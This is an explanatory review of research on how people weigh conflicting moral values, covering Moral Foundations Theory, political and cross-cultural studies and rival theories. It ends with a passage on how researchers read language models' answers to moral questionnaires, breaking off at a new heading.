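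People seem most likely to weigh values against each other when both sides of the conflict are morally serious, they can see what each choice would sacrifice, and a middle option exists. They act most as if one value always comes first when someone offers them money or convenience to give up a value they hold sacred. If the friend offered the employee a share of the extra pay for her silence, she might refuse without asking how much. If he instead reminded her that he had three children and would lose his job, she would be more likely to consider how many hours he had padded. But researchers have tested these patterns mainly with lives, land and money, so it is less certain that people treat everyday conflicts between loyalty and fairness the same way.

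## How far do politics and culture predict the ranking?

Graham and colleagues found that liberals emphasise care and fairness, while conservatives draw more evenly on all five moral foundations. But much of the evidence came from ratings of abstract considerations and principles, and Blumenau and Lauderdale suspected that such ratings exaggerate the difference. People may describe their morality in a way that fits their politics and still react to a particular act much as their opponents do. Blumenau and Lauderdale therefore asked people which of two acts was worse.

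### Comparing concrete violations

In February 2022 the polling company YouGov showed the comparisons to 1,598 people in Britain and 2,375 in the United States, and supplied weights to make the samples representative. The researchers used 74 vignettes, lightly edited from the collection by Clifford and colleagues: 26 for care, 14 for authority, 13 for loyalty, 12 for fairness and 9 for purity. Each respondent saw six pairs and said which act was more wrong, or that the two were "about the same". In one pair, a man lied about how many days he had taken off work (fairness) and another man punished his dog by leaving it out in the rain (care).

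Six answers are too few to show anybody's personal ranking. The researchers pooled the answers and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each vignette a score that rises the more often people judge it worse than others. Leaving aside the "about the same" answers, the model is

log(P(a,b) / P(b,a)) = s(a) − s(b),

where P(a,b) is the probability that a respondent judges act a to be worse than act b, and s(a) and s(b) are the scores of the two acts. If the scores are equal, respondents are equally likely to pick either act. If they differ by 1, respondents pick the higher-scoring act about 73 per cent of the time.

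The model then divides each score into two parts:

s(a) = m(f) + v(a),

where m(f) is the average for acts that violate foundation f, and v(a) is the amount by which act a differs from that average. Suppose purity violations average 0.5 and eating a pizza off a corpse scores 2. The foundation accounts for 0.5 of that score and the particular act for the other 1.5.

Blumenau and Lauderdale call s(a) the "severity" of a violation, but it measures how wrong the act seems overall, which reflects both the weight of the value and the severity of the breach. Similarly, m(f) reflects the weight of a foundation but also depends on which acts the researchers included.

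In both countries, people judged the acts in the care, fairness and purity vignettes to be worse on average than those in the loyalty and authority vignettes. Purity's high position is surprising because people usually rate it low in questionnaires. Perhaps people underestimate how much purity matters to them when they think about it in the abstract. The researchers accept that purity may also have ranked high because its vignettes describe more extreme acts.

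The foundations accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in the vignettes' scores in Britain and 31 per cent in the United States. The rest was variation between acts that violate the same foundation. So we can't predict very well how wrong people will think an act is just from knowing that it is disloyal rather than unfair.

### Liberals and conservatives on the same acts

The researchers next let the average for each foundation vary with respondents' self-reported politics on a seven-point scale. This comparison is more reliable than the ranking of foundations because every political group judged the same acts.

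Some political differences were in the direction that Moral Foundations Theory predicts. People on the left judged violations of care more harshly, and people on the right judged violations of loyalty and authority more harshly. Politics made no difference to judgements of purity and almost none to fairness, although the most liberal Americans may have given fairness somewhat more weight than others. The differences were too small to change the overall order. Conservatives, like liberals, judged the care, fairness and purity vignettes to be worse on average than the loyalty and authority ones.

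In April 2023, Blumenau and Lauderdale repeated the experiment with 2,321 Americans, using pairs of items from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire instead of vignettes. Half the respondents said which of two considerations was more relevant to their moral thinking, and the other half said which of two statements they agreed with more. The table shows how strongly the scores of opposed political groups correlated in each experiment.

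| Groups | Vignettes, Britain | Vignettes, United States | Questionnaire items, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| Strongly left and strongly right | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.05 |

Respondents compared pairs in both experiments, so the contrast can't come from the difference between choosing and rating. The contrast suggests that people disagree much more about moral principles than about particular wrongs. The figures for the political extremes are the least certain. Only 4.5 per cent of the British respondents placed themselves at either end of the scale, and the plausible range for their correlation runs from 0.26 to 0.89. Voting gave a clearer result, with a correlation of 0.95 between the vignette scores of Trump and Biden voters.

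These high correlations are partly to be expected, because the vignettes range from tactless remarks to eating off a corpse, and almost any two groups would agree about such large differences. Blumenau and Lauderdale also left out overtly political subjects, arguing that people's views on an issue such as abortion may come from their party rather than their moral intuitions. The correlations therefore don't show whether liberals and conservatives would agree about more political acts, such as the flag-burning in Graham and colleagues' study of money.

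The result for purity is also less certain than the overall agreement. Clifford and colleagues found a strong link between politics and judgements of purity when 416 Americans aged 18 to 40 rated vignettes one at a time. Blumenau and Lauderdale attribute the difference between the two studies' results to the earlier study's design and unrepresentative sample. This explanation is plausible but untested.

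The correlations compare group averages. Two liberals may disagree sharply even if the average liberal agrees with the average conservative. Regenwetter and colleagues found that rankings differed greatly among just 28 people, and politics may explain very little of that variation.

### Relative priorities in Portugal

Costa and Moreira (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Unveiling the Moral Priorities of Liberals and Conservatives*. They gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to 425 Portuguese adults, 301 of them women, according to *Researchers uncover different hierarchies of moral concern among liberals and conservatives* (Dolan, 2025). To measure relative priorities, they subtracted each person's average score across the foundations from their score on each foundation. After this adjustment, liberals scored higher on care and fairness, and conservatives on loyalty, authority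 and purity.

The adjustment removes a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings, but the results are easy to misread. Here are two invented respondents:

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal's ratings (average 2.6) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Liberal's adjusted scores | +1.4 | +1.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| Conservative's ratings (average 4.4) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
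| Conservative's adjusted scores | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

After adjustment, the conservative scores lower than the liberal on care and higher on loyalty, even though she gave care a higher rating than he did, and a higher rating than she gave loyalty. A difference of this kind therefore doesn't establish Dolan's conclusion that conservatives place group cohesion above individual welfare. The adjusted scores also always add up to zero, so they have the same constant-sum problem as the shares in the Moral Foundations Conflict Task.

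Costa and Moreira also used a cluster analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of answers. They found three groups:

- **Individuators** (about 38 per cent of the sample) scored high on care and fairness and low on the other foundations. They were the most likely to be liberal.
- **High Moralists** (26 per cent) scored high on all five foundations, especially loyalty, authority and purity. They were the most religious and the most resistant to social change.
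- **Low Moralists** (20 per cent) scored below average on all five, but tended to place themselves on the right.

These shares add up to only 84 per cent, and Dolan does not account for the rest. The Low Moralists had similar economic views to the High Moralists but were less religious and less attached to tradition. So two people on the right can have very different moral profiles, and comparing the average liberal with the average conservative would not show this. The shares may not apply to Portugal as a whole, because the researchers recruited people by asking earlier participants to invite others.

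### How both results can hold

Two groups can give values different weights and still agree about most acts. Suppose liberals give care a weight of 3 and loyalty a weight of 2, while conservatives give each a weight of 2.5. Multiplying weight by severity gives the wrongness of four acts:

| Act | Severity | Wrongness to liberals | Wrongness to conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild harm | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
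| Mild disloyalty | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Serious harm | 6 | 18 | 15 |
| Serious disloyalty | 8 | 16 | 20 |

The two groups' scores for the four acts correlate at 0.94, even though the groups would give different answers if asked whether care matters more than loyalty. They disagree about only one of the six possible pairs, serious harm against serious disloyalty. The acts differ so much in severity that the weights rarely change which one is judged worse. If so, politics should matter most when two breaches are close in severity, as they may be for the employee whose friend padded his hours.

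It is also possible that liberals and conservatives weigh values in much the same way and only talk about morality differently, as Blumenau and Lauderdale suggest. People's quick choices in the Moral Foundations Conflict Task did differ along political lines, but most of the phrases were nearly as abstract as the questionnaire, so the results can't settle the question. A better test would ask liberals and conservatives to choose between concrete breaches of different values that both groups had independently judged to be about equally severe.

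### Judging people instead of acts

Frimer, Biesanz and colleagues (2013), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Common Moral Foundations When Making Moral Judgments*, looked for political differences in how people judge famous figures. They took 40 names from *Time* magazine's list of the most influential people of the twentieth century, including Mother Teresa, Ronald Reagan and Adolf Hitler. 100 American social scientists rated how far each figure had promoted or undermined each moral foundation, and liberals and conservatives largely agreed. Then 177 other professors, from colleges with a liberal or conservative reputation, rated how moral each figure was.

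Both liberal and conservative professors gave higher moral ratings to figures who had promoted care, fairness and purity. Purity mattered more to conservatives, but the two sides differed most on authority. Strong liberals gave lower ratings to figures who had promoted authority, while for strong conservatives it made no statistically significant difference. Loyalty did not predict either side's ratings, perhaps because nearly all the figures had promoted loyalty to their own group.

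The effect of authority is hard to isolate because figures who had promoted it tended to score low on care (a correlation of −0.56) and fairness (−0.71). Liberals may therefore have objected to cruelty or injustice rather than to authority itself.

Among the professors, the model's estimates for strong liberals and strong conservatives correlated at only 0.35. When Frimer and colleagues repeated the study with 222 members of the public, the correlation was 0.76. The professors may have had more settled political views of these figures. Among them, the most divisive figures were the birth-control campaigner Margaret Sanger, Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, whose reputations are closely tied to political disputes. Opinions of Mother Teresa differed much less. This fits the idea that political disagreement depends heavily on what people are judging and is weakest for anonymous acts without political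 content.

### Lying for a friend

Liberals and conservatives in one country may agree about so much because they share a culture. Researchers have often compared countries using a dilemma devised by two American sociologists, Stouffer and Toby. Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner (1997), in *Riding the Waves of Culture*, put it to employees of international companies. In the dilemma, you are in a car with a close friend, who hits a pedestrian while driving at least 35 miles per hour in a 20-mile-per-hour zone. There are no other witnesses. His lawyer says you may save him from serious consequences by testifying under oath that he was driving at 20.

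Respondents said whether the friend had a definite right, some right or no right to expect this help, and whether they would give the false testimony. Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner counted them as putting the rule first if they said "no right", or if they said "some right" but would refuse to lie. The figures therefore reflect both what respondents thought a friend may expect and what they predicted they would do.

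Across 31 countries, the share who put the rule first ranged from 32 per cent in Venezuela to 97 per cent in Switzerland. The researchers also used two similar dilemmas. In one, a journalist has to review a friend's bad restaurant. In the other, an insurance company's doctor must decide whether to play down minor doubts about a friend's health. The table gives the percentage who put the rule first in some of the countries.

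| Country | Pedestrian | Restaurant | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 37 | 45 | 44 |
| Russia | 44 | 47 | 29 |
| China | 47 | 50 | 57 |
| Japan | 68 | 55 | 64 |
| France | 73 | 63 | 54 |
| Czech Republic | 83 | 49 | 24 |
| Britain | 91 | 58 | 60 |
| United States | 93 | 66 | 57 |
| Switzerland | 97 | 71 | 68 |

Americans were 46 percentage points more likely than Chinese respondents to put the rule first in the pedestrian case, but the two groups were equally likely to do so in the insurance case. The share of Czech respondents who put the rule first fell from 83 per cent in the pedestrian case to 24 per cent in the insurance case. A country with a fixed priority between rules and friendship would shift much less between cases. Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner suggest that Japanese and Indonesian respondents favoured the rule in the insurance case because they owed loyalty to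 the company as well as to the friend. Loyalty can therefore support either side of the dilemma, as it can in whistleblowing.

In the researchers' workshops, people also disagreed about how the pedestrian's injuries affect the conflict. Participants who favoured the rule tended to feel less obliged to help the friend as the injuries got worse, while those who favoured friendship tended to feel more obliged, because the friend was in greater trouble. At one workshop, a British woman and a French airline employee both wanted to know the pedestrian's condition, then found they would draw opposite conclusions from it. A worse accident makes both breaches more serious, because lying conceals a greater wrong and refusing to lie exposes the friend to a harsher penalty. These are anecdotes, but they show that people can agree on the facts of a case and still disagree about which breach those facts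 make worse.

The national figures come from a database of 30,000 people at 30 companies, about three-quarters of them managers and the rest administrative staff. The researchers sought at least 100 people with similar jobs in each country. Even a random sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the difference between France and Poland (73 and 74 per cent in the pedestrian case) is too small to be meaningful, but the gap between Venezuela and Switzerland is far too large to be chance. Staff of international companies may also differ from their compatriots, and by different amounts in different countries. Global IQ's *Fons Trompenaars' Seven Cultural Dimensions* points out that Trompenaars never consistently disclosed the number of respondents per country. The answers are at least about thirty years old, and some of these countries have changed a great deal since.

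### Whom a self-driving car should spare

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected far more data through an online game. In each scenario, a self-driving car cannot avoid killing somebody, and the player chooses who dies. The scenarios vary nine factors, such as the number of people on each side, their ages, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. The researchers analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Other researchers have since given the game to language models.

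Worldwide, the probability of players sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones, so in a straight choice between the two, they spared the young about three times in four. Players also strongly preferred to spare humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

To compare cultures, Awad and colleagues used the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped those with similar preferences. They found three clusters:

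- **Western:** North America and much of Europe
- **Eastern:** many countries in East Asia and the Islamic world, including Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia
- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some territories with French influence

The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern players also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for women. All three clusters gave similar priority to people crossing legally, although players from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more lenient towards jaywalkers. Countries culturally closer to the United States also tended to have preferences closer to American ones, with a correlation of 0.49.

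The clusters may make countries look more divided than they are. The researchers standardised each country's scores before grouping them, so the clusters reflect how countries differ from the average, even on preferences that most of them share. The game also measures how much weight players give to features such as age and legality, rather than to moral foundations. Care, for example, applies to both a child and a pensioner, so sparing one over the other doesn't show how a player ranks care against other foundations.

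The players were volunteers who found the game online. National samples ranged from 101 to 448,125 people. Even the largest may be unrepresentative, because having more volunteers makes an estimate more precise but does not correct for who chose to play.

Among the 492,921 players who completed a survey about themselves, politics, age, education, gender, income and religion had no sizeable effect on any of the nine preferences. When Awad and colleagues split the players into two groups by each characteristic, both groups leaned the same way on average on every choice, such as young against old or many lives against few.

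## What does Moral Foundations Theory leave unexplained?

Someone's politics or country only slightly helps predict which of two conflicting moral values they will sacrifice. Moral Foundations Theory should help more because it is about the values themselves. But to predict whether an employee will report a friend for padding his hours, a theory would have to answer five questions.

| Question | In the employee's case | What the theory supplies |
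|---|---|---|
| Which values are at stake? | Fairness and loyalty, perhaps also care and authority | A list of likely candidates |
| How severe is each breach? | How many hours he padded, and how close the friendship is | No measure of severity |
| How much weight does each value have? | Whether unfairness or disloyalty counts for more with her | Scores for how strongly she endorses each value |
| How do the values combine? | By weighing, by strict priority or in some other way | No rule |
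| How does the situation change the answer? | Whether the culprit is a friend or a stranger, for example | A general account of how culture shapes values |

The theory does best on the first question, although many acts involve several foundations at once. In *Different judgment frameworks for moral compliance and moral violation*, Shirai and Watanabe (2024) asked 1,555 people in Japan to rate how relevant each foundation was to short episodes, from 0 to 100 per cent. Episodes written to show betrayal averaged 64 per cent for loyalty and 54 per cent for fairness, and episodes about harm averaged 77 per cent for care and 60 per cent for fairness. Clifford and colleagues avoided this overlap in their vignettes by discarding acts that seemed to violate two foundations, but the employee has to weigh both foundations in her decision.

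Haidt and his colleagues can't fairly be blamed for all the gaps, because they developed the theory to understand variation between cultures, as Haidt explains in a comment reproduced in Bet On It's *Haidt Responds*. Graham and colleagues also defend it on grounds of "pragmatic validity", meaning its usefulness for answering existing questions and raising new ones, and it has been useful in that sense. Problems arise when people treat scores from its tests as a ranking that predicts choices.

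### Rankings of values or rankings of examples

A respondent asked to judge a breach of loyalty always judges a particular act, even if they have to imagine one. The result of any comparison of values therefore depends on the acts as well as the values.

A man might give fairness a weight of 3 and loyalty a weight of 2, and judge how wrong an act is by multiplying its severity by the weight of the value it violates. One researcher asks him to compare cheating in an exam (severity 3) with a tactless joke about his own country (severity 1). The totals are 9 and 2, so he seems to put fairness first. Another researcher asks him to compare jumping a queue (severity 1) with selling his country's military secrets (severity 6). The totals are now 3 and 12, so he seems to put loyalty first, even though his weights are the same in both studies.

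Using more examples doesn't remove the problem. Shirai and Watanabe used about 30 episodes for each kind of violation, and participants rated the morality of the main character from 1 (extremely immoral) to 9 (extremely moral). The averages were 2.05 for harm, 2.57 for impurity, 2.61 for unfairness, 3.04 for disrespect towards authority and 3.26 for betrayal. These averages suggest a ranking with care at the top and loyalty at the bottom, but a researcher who happened to pick serious betrayals and mild harms would have found the opposite order, because the worst betrayal averaged 1.82 and the mildest harm 3.01.

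A larger collection would help only if it fairly represented all the betrayals and harms that people might commit, and no one knows what such a collection would contain. In *An Empirically-Derived Taxonomy of Moral Concepts*, Landy and Bartels (2017) doubt that a representative sample of violations is possible, so they chose examples that were about equally wrong instead. In five preliminary studies with 1,267 people, they tested 244 descriptions of behaviour and selected seven violations of each of the six foundations, including liberty. One care violation was driving past an injured man on an empty road, and one authority violation was emailing colleagues to call the boss an "idiot". The average wrongness of the six sets ranged only from 5.20 to 5.26 on a scale from 1 to 9, so with suitable examples, people judge violations of the different foundations to be about equally wrong.

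Matching examples in this way is a good basis for many experiments, but it can't show how much weight each value has. Equal wrongness means only that weight multiplied by severity is the same for each act. To separate the two, researchers need a measure of severity that doesn't depend on how wrong people think the act is, such as how much damage it did or how often the person did it.

Giving each value a fixed weight may not capture how a person prioritises them. Rottman and Young (2019) found that judgements of harmful acts depend strongly on the frequency and magnitude of the offence, while judgements of impure acts, such as sacrilege, depend on them much less. Suppose a harmful act has a wrongness of 3 and each repetition adds 1, while an impure act has a wrongness of 5 and each repetition adds 0.1. The impure act is worse if each happens once (5 against 3), but the harmful act is worse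 if each happens five times (7 against 5.4). No single pair of weights would describe this person's judgements, because repetition adds more wrongness to the harmful act than to the impure one.

The severity problem undermines claims that individuals or people in general rank one foundation above another, but it does not undermine comparisons between groups that judged the same acts.

### Objections to the foundations themselves

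Other critics question whether there are five foundations to rank. Landy and Bartels note that endorsements of care and fairness are highly correlated, as are endorsements of loyalty, authority and purity, while correlations between the two sets are much lower. One score for the individualising foundations (care and fairness) and one for the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity) might therefore describe questionnaire answers about as well as five scores. Defenders of the theory can reply that answers to the second version of the questionnaire formed two clusters in only three of 19 countries, so two scores would often be too few.

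The number of clusters matters less for predicting choices than this debate suggests. Clusters show how people differ from one another. If people who care more than average about suffering also care more than average about fairness, the two concerns will form one cluster, even if all of them would always sacrifice fairness to prevent suffering.

Low reliability is a more practical problem. The four loyalty statements in one of Graham and colleagues' early studies had an internal consistency of only 0.24. On the usual statistical assumptions, the highest correlation that such a scale can be expected to have with anything else is the square root of 0.24, or about 0.49. Predicting a conflict is harder still, because it requires the difference between two scores, and differences contain the errors of both. If two scales vary by the same amount, the reliability of the difference between them is

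(average reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation).

Two respectable scales with reliabilities of 0.70 and a correlation of 0.50 would give a difference with a reliability of only 0.40.

Atari and colleagues' revised questionnaire dealt with part of this problem. The low figure for loyalty also seems defensible, because family, country and team are different objects of loyalty and answers about them should not always agree. But this makes a single loyalty score a poor guide to what someone will do when loyalty to a friend conflicts with loyalty to an employer.

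A further objection is that people may adopt moral principles to suit their politics. A conservative might endorse respect for authority because other conservatives do, in which case her score would be a result of her political views and could not explain them. Blumenau and Lauderdale found that the left and right disagree far more about abstract principles than about particular acts, as we would expect if people often adopted principles this way. But the same pattern could appear if people held their principles sincerely and applied them loosely. A correlation at one moment can't show whether the politics or the principles came first, so researchers have to follow the same people over time and see whether their politics change before their moral scores do.

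Haidt's account of the theory's origins partly defends it, because foundations chosen to explain cultural differences could be real even if they don't cause anyone's politics. But politics did influence later versions. In the same comment, Haidt says that applying the theory to politics exposed gaps in how it treated liberty and fairness.

Critics also strongly dispute the claim that the foundations are innate. They argue that the theory's founders use "innate" and "module" ambiguously, that their list leaves out equally good candidates, and that separate moral modules don't fit what neuroscientists know about how the brain develops and works. Haidt, Graham and Peter Ditto reply on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that they never meant modules that work in isolation. They defend only the more modest idea of an innate "first draft" that experience edits.

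This reply answers the objection about modules by weakening the claim. The weaker claim is close to the view that biology and culture both contribute to moral judgement, which most researchers had come to favour by the early twenty-first century, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*. The reply does not answer the complaint that the theory leaves out candidate foundations. Landy and Bartels suggest honesty as an especially strong candidate, and padding a timesheet involves lying. Even if the foundations were innate, that wouldn't settle a conflict between them, because a child could be born ready to learn both fairness and loyalty without being born ready to prefer either.

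### Harm as a common measure

Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein's theory of dyadic morality offers a simpler account of conflict. In SPSP's *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, they propose that people compare an act with a mental template of harm and condemn it more strongly the more closely it matches. The template is "dyadic" because it has two parts, someone who intends harm and someone vulnerable who suffers it. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2017) still allows for many moral values, but explains them as different kinds of perceived harm.

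If this is right, the employee compares the harm she sees in cheating the client with the harm she sees in exposing her friend, and rejects the option that seems more harmful. She doesn't have to compare fairness with loyalty directly. Two people who agree on the facts may still decide differently because they see different victims.

To test whether political opponents share this template, Schein and Gray ran seven experiments. In one, participants rated the immorality of acts that were harmful, unfair, disloyal, disobedient or impure. Across the experiments, differences between liberals and conservatives were rarely statistically significant. Haidt, Graham and Ditto object that the samples had only 79 to 111 people and that Schein and Gray counted moderates as conservatives. The objection about size is serious because, with 100 people split evenly between the two groups, a real difference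 of 0.3 standard deviations would reach significance only about a third of the time.

They also accuse Gray and his colleagues of switching between a strong claim, that all moral judgement is about harm, and a weak one, that harm is the most important of several moral concerns. Haidt and his co-authors accept something like the weak claim. They concede that the foundations are not equally important in Western cultures, even among conservatives, and that people tend to imagine a victim when none is obvious. Shirai and Watanabe's results also fit the weak claim, since harm got the worst ratings of any kind of violation, though the choice of episodes may have contributed. But only the strong claim implies that every moral conflict is a comparison of harms. If fairness counts separately, as Haidt and his co-authors say Schein and Gray's own data indicate, we still need to know how much unfairness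 outweighs how much harm.

Rottman and Young's experiments come closest to a decisive test of the strong claim that all condemnation is a response to harm. If that were true, the size and frequency of an offence should matter about as much for impurity as for violence, but they mattered less for impurity. A supporter of dyadic morality could answer that impure acts tend to be strange as well as wrong, and that strangeness may affect how people judge them. Comparing impure acts with equally strange harmful acts would help to separate these explanations.

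Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) argue that theories of morality should also explain real disputes. Their example is the American rule requiring health insurance to cover contraception. Liberals saw the rule as fair treatment for a historically disadvantaged group and thought it placed no tangible burden on religious people, since nobody would have to use contraception and insurers would pay. Conservatives also saw the rule as a matter of deep principle. Researchers can always describe such principles as concerns about harm to women or to religious believers, but unless they measure perceived harm separately from condemnation, they can make that description fit any verdict after the fact and can't use it to predict one.

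### Relationships and cooperation

In Tage Rai and Alan Fiske's theory of relationship regulation, people have four moral motives (unity, hierarchy, equality and proportionality), and the relationship they are in determines which one applies. Close friends may owe each other help without keeping count, whereas an employer and a contractor owe each other what they agreed. The employee's conflict arises because she is both a friend and a colleague of the man who padded his hours. To predict her decision, we would need to know which relationship she thinks governs the situation.

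In Waytz and colleagues' whistleblowing experiments, people were much less willing to report a close relative than a stranger for the same offence. This supports the idea that relationships matter, but it doesn't favour relationship regulation over ordinary weighing, because a person who gives each value a fixed weight would behave the same way if betraying a relative were a more severe breach of loyalty. A better test would keep the offence and its consequences the same but change how people understand the relationship, for example by describing the same two people as friends or as business partners.

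According to the theory of morality as cooperation, moral rules exist because they help people to cooperate. Shirai and Watanabe report that Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse identified seven types of cooperative behaviour and found that people considered them morally good across 60 diverse societies. This is evidence that the values are widespread, but a society can approve of all seven without having a settled view on which should take priority when they conflict. For instance, helping a relative and sharing fairly with strangers are both cooperative, but a person with one job to offer may have to choose between them. A theory of cooperation might predict that people favour whichever option preserves the more valuable partnership, but evidence that they approve of each behaviour doesn't test that prediction.

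### How people group different wrongs

Landy and Bartels used their matched violations to study which wrongs people think go together. In the first study, 372 Americans read about a person who had committed one violation and estimated how likely that person was to commit another. For example, they might estimate how likely someone who pushes ahead in a queue is to drive past an injured man. If people think in terms of individualising and binding foundations, they should expect a disloyal person to be more likely to be impure than unfair.

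The average estimate linking loyalty and fairness violations was 55 per cent, against 35 per cent for loyalty and purity. Landy and Bartels had expected the link between loyalty and purity to be stronger. They concluded that people put wrongs into three groups. The largest, which they call "propriety", contains breaches of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and politeness. Purity and liberty each form a group of their own.

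The size of this result depends on how researchers allow for rare behaviour. People may think a rude employee is unlikely to do something impure because few people do. In the third study, 367 participants therefore also estimated how likely each act was when they knew nothing about the person, and the researchers measured how much the estimate changed. For example, if learning that someone jumped a queue raised the estimate for ignoring an injured man from 30 to 65 per cent, the change was 35 points. On this measure, the three groups still fitted the answers better than the individualising and binding sets did, but only slightly. This held for 62 per cent of participants, and the typical correlation was 0.04. In a fourth study without this correction, the figures were 96 per cent and 0.45. The fourth study also used different questions, so the correction may not account for the whole difference.

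Landy and Bartels don't think their results refute Moral Foundations Theory, because expecting certain wrongs to go together is different from valuing certain things together. For the same reason, we can't use the three groups to predict which value the employee will choose, though they may help us predict what others will think of her. If she stays silent, her colleagues may decide that she breaks rules in general and expect her to be careless about their welfare too.

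### Agents, deeds and consequences

In the agent-deed-consequence model, people quickly judge a person's character and intentions, the act, and its results, then combine the three judgements. Loyalty could count as part of the person's character and honesty as part of the deed, so conflicts arise more between aspects of a case than between moral foundations.

In *Deciphering moral intuition*, Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018) tested the model with two stories. In the first, a doctor suspects that a man has syphilis. The man has been either loyal to his wife or unfaithful, and either tells her the truth or lies. Later, either he turns out to be healthy, or he is ill and his wife has symptoms. In the second, a jewel thief hijacks a small plane. A passenger who teaches martial arts wants to protect either the other passengers or the stolen jewels, and he either calms the thief or cripples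 him. Either everyone on board survives, or the four passengers and the pilot die.

The researchers varied all three parts independently, creating eight versions of each story. In the first experiment, 525 people judged every version of the syphilis story. In the second, 786 people each judged one version of both stories. The table shows how much each improvement raised people's ratings of the moral acceptability of the man's action, on a scale from 1 to 10.

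| Improvement | Syphilis, first experiment | Syphilis, second experiment | Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better character or motive | 1.86 | 2.05 | 0.50 |
| Better deed | 4.44 | 4.17 | 1.46 |
| Better outcome | 0.55 | 1.21 | 2.93 |

The deed mattered most in the syphilis story and the outcome mattered most in the hijacking, so the two stories gave opposite results when a good deed conflicted with a good outcome. If the husband was loyal, the researchers' estimates imply an average of 8.1 for telling the truth when illness followed, and 4.3 for lying when good health followed. If the passenger wanted to protect people, the averages were 6.5 for calming the thief when people died, and 8.3 for crippling him when they lived.

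The model explains more about how moral considerations combine than Moral Foundations Theory does, although its simplest rule was wrong in one of these cases. In Dubljević and colleagues' formula, good character and good consequences outweigh a bad deed and produce a positive judgement. But the loyal husband who lied and turned out to be healthy scored 4.3, well below the middle of the scale. In the syphilis story, telling the truth also improved judgements more if the man had been loyal than if he had been unfaithful, which simply adding the effects of character, deed and consequences would not predict.

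Dubljević and colleagues conclude that the weight of each part depends on the context, and suggest that consequences matter more when the stakes are high. This is plausible, but the severity problem applies here too. The deaths of five people are far worse than a curable disease, and crippling an armed hijacker may be less wrong than lying to one's wife about an infection. So a person who used the same weights in both stories could show the same reversal. To show that the weights themselves had changed, the researchers would have needed outcomes and deeds whose severity they could compare across the stories.

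### Predicting choices from measured values

Psychological Value Theory comes closer to supplying everything on the list, but for a narrower kind of choice. Its main idea is that people assign a value to each option and try to choose the one with the higher value, using the same mental process for moral dilemmas as for choices about food or money. *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* reports three experiments that used values from American students to predict the choices of students in Britain and China.

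The method had three steps:

1. American students gave a number to the value of various people, such as a nun, a soldier or a thief, compared with a chimpanzee worth 1,000 points. Because answers varied, each kind of person had a spread of values.
2. The researchers calculated how far the spreads for each pair overlapped. A large overlap meant that the two had similar values.
3. Other students decided whether to save one person at the cost of another's life. The theory predicts that they will usually save the person with the higher value, but will be slower and less consistent when the values overlap more.

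The choices and response times followed this pattern closely. In the first experiment, the model accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in the averaged answers of 32 British participants. In the second, 58 British participants chose between groups of different sizes, such as 3 nuns and 47 soldiers, and the model accounted for 91 per cent. The difference in numbers explained only 34 per cent of the variation in which group they saved and had no detectable effect on how quickly they decided, so people were not simply saving the larger group.

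The third experiment repeated the second with 39 participants in China. The American values accounted for only 32 per cent of the variation at first, but for 93 per cent once the researchers allowed for a strong initial leaning towards doing nothing. The model has two thresholds of evidence, as the drift-diffusion model does, and the Chinese participants started much nearer the one for not acting. They therefore seemed to value the people in the dilemmas much as Americans did, but needed more evidence before causing a death themselves. Researchers who recorded only the participants' choices might have mistaken this reluctance for a difference in values.

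These results are impressive, but "prediction" needs qualification. The values came from other people, which is a strength, but the researchers estimated the threshold, the initial leaning and several other quantities from the answers they were trying to explain. The model still did well when they fitted it to part of the data and tested it on the rest. The researchers also excluded six British participants who chose the higher-valued option no more often than chance, because they assumed these people weren't paying attention. Some of them may have had different values. Because the model describes averages, it can't show what any one person will do.

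The larger limitation is that the theory assigns values to people but doesn't assign a value to fairness or loyalty. To extend it, researchers could ask one group how bad it is to betray a friend's confidence and how bad it is to conceal 20 falsely reported hours, then use the answers to predict another group's choices between the two. This would avoid the severity problem, because people would rate particular acts and nobody would have to rank the foundations. The predictions might still fail if people rate acts differently when they see them side by side, as they did in Landy, Lemli and colleagues' experiments with sacrificial dilemmas.

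## Do language models rank moral values?

Researchers have given language models many of the questionnaires and vignettes that psychologists wrote for people, and several report that models put care and fairness first. But a model could favour care on average without its answers fitting any ranking. The conclusions researchers can draw also depend on how they obtain the answers.

### How researchers read a model's answer

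A researcher sends the model a prompt containing instructions and a question. In a typical prompt from *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Peter Kirgis asks the model how wrong it is for a girl to laugh at another student who forgets her lines in a school play, and tells it to reply with a number from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong).

Language models write one token at a time. A token can be a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. It then picks one, usually at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers.

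One way to deal with this is to ask the model many times and see how much its answer varies. Another is to read the probabilities it assigns to the possible first tokens. If "3" has a probability of 0.7 and "2" has 0.3, the average rating is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.7. The researcher can calculate this average from a single prompt, but could only estimate a person's average by asking the same question repeatedly.

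First-token probabilities also have drawbacks. Some companies don't release them, and the probabilities reflect the model's answer before it has written any reasoning. Wasson and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues in which these probabilities did not match the answers the models then wrote.

### Questionnaires and vignettes

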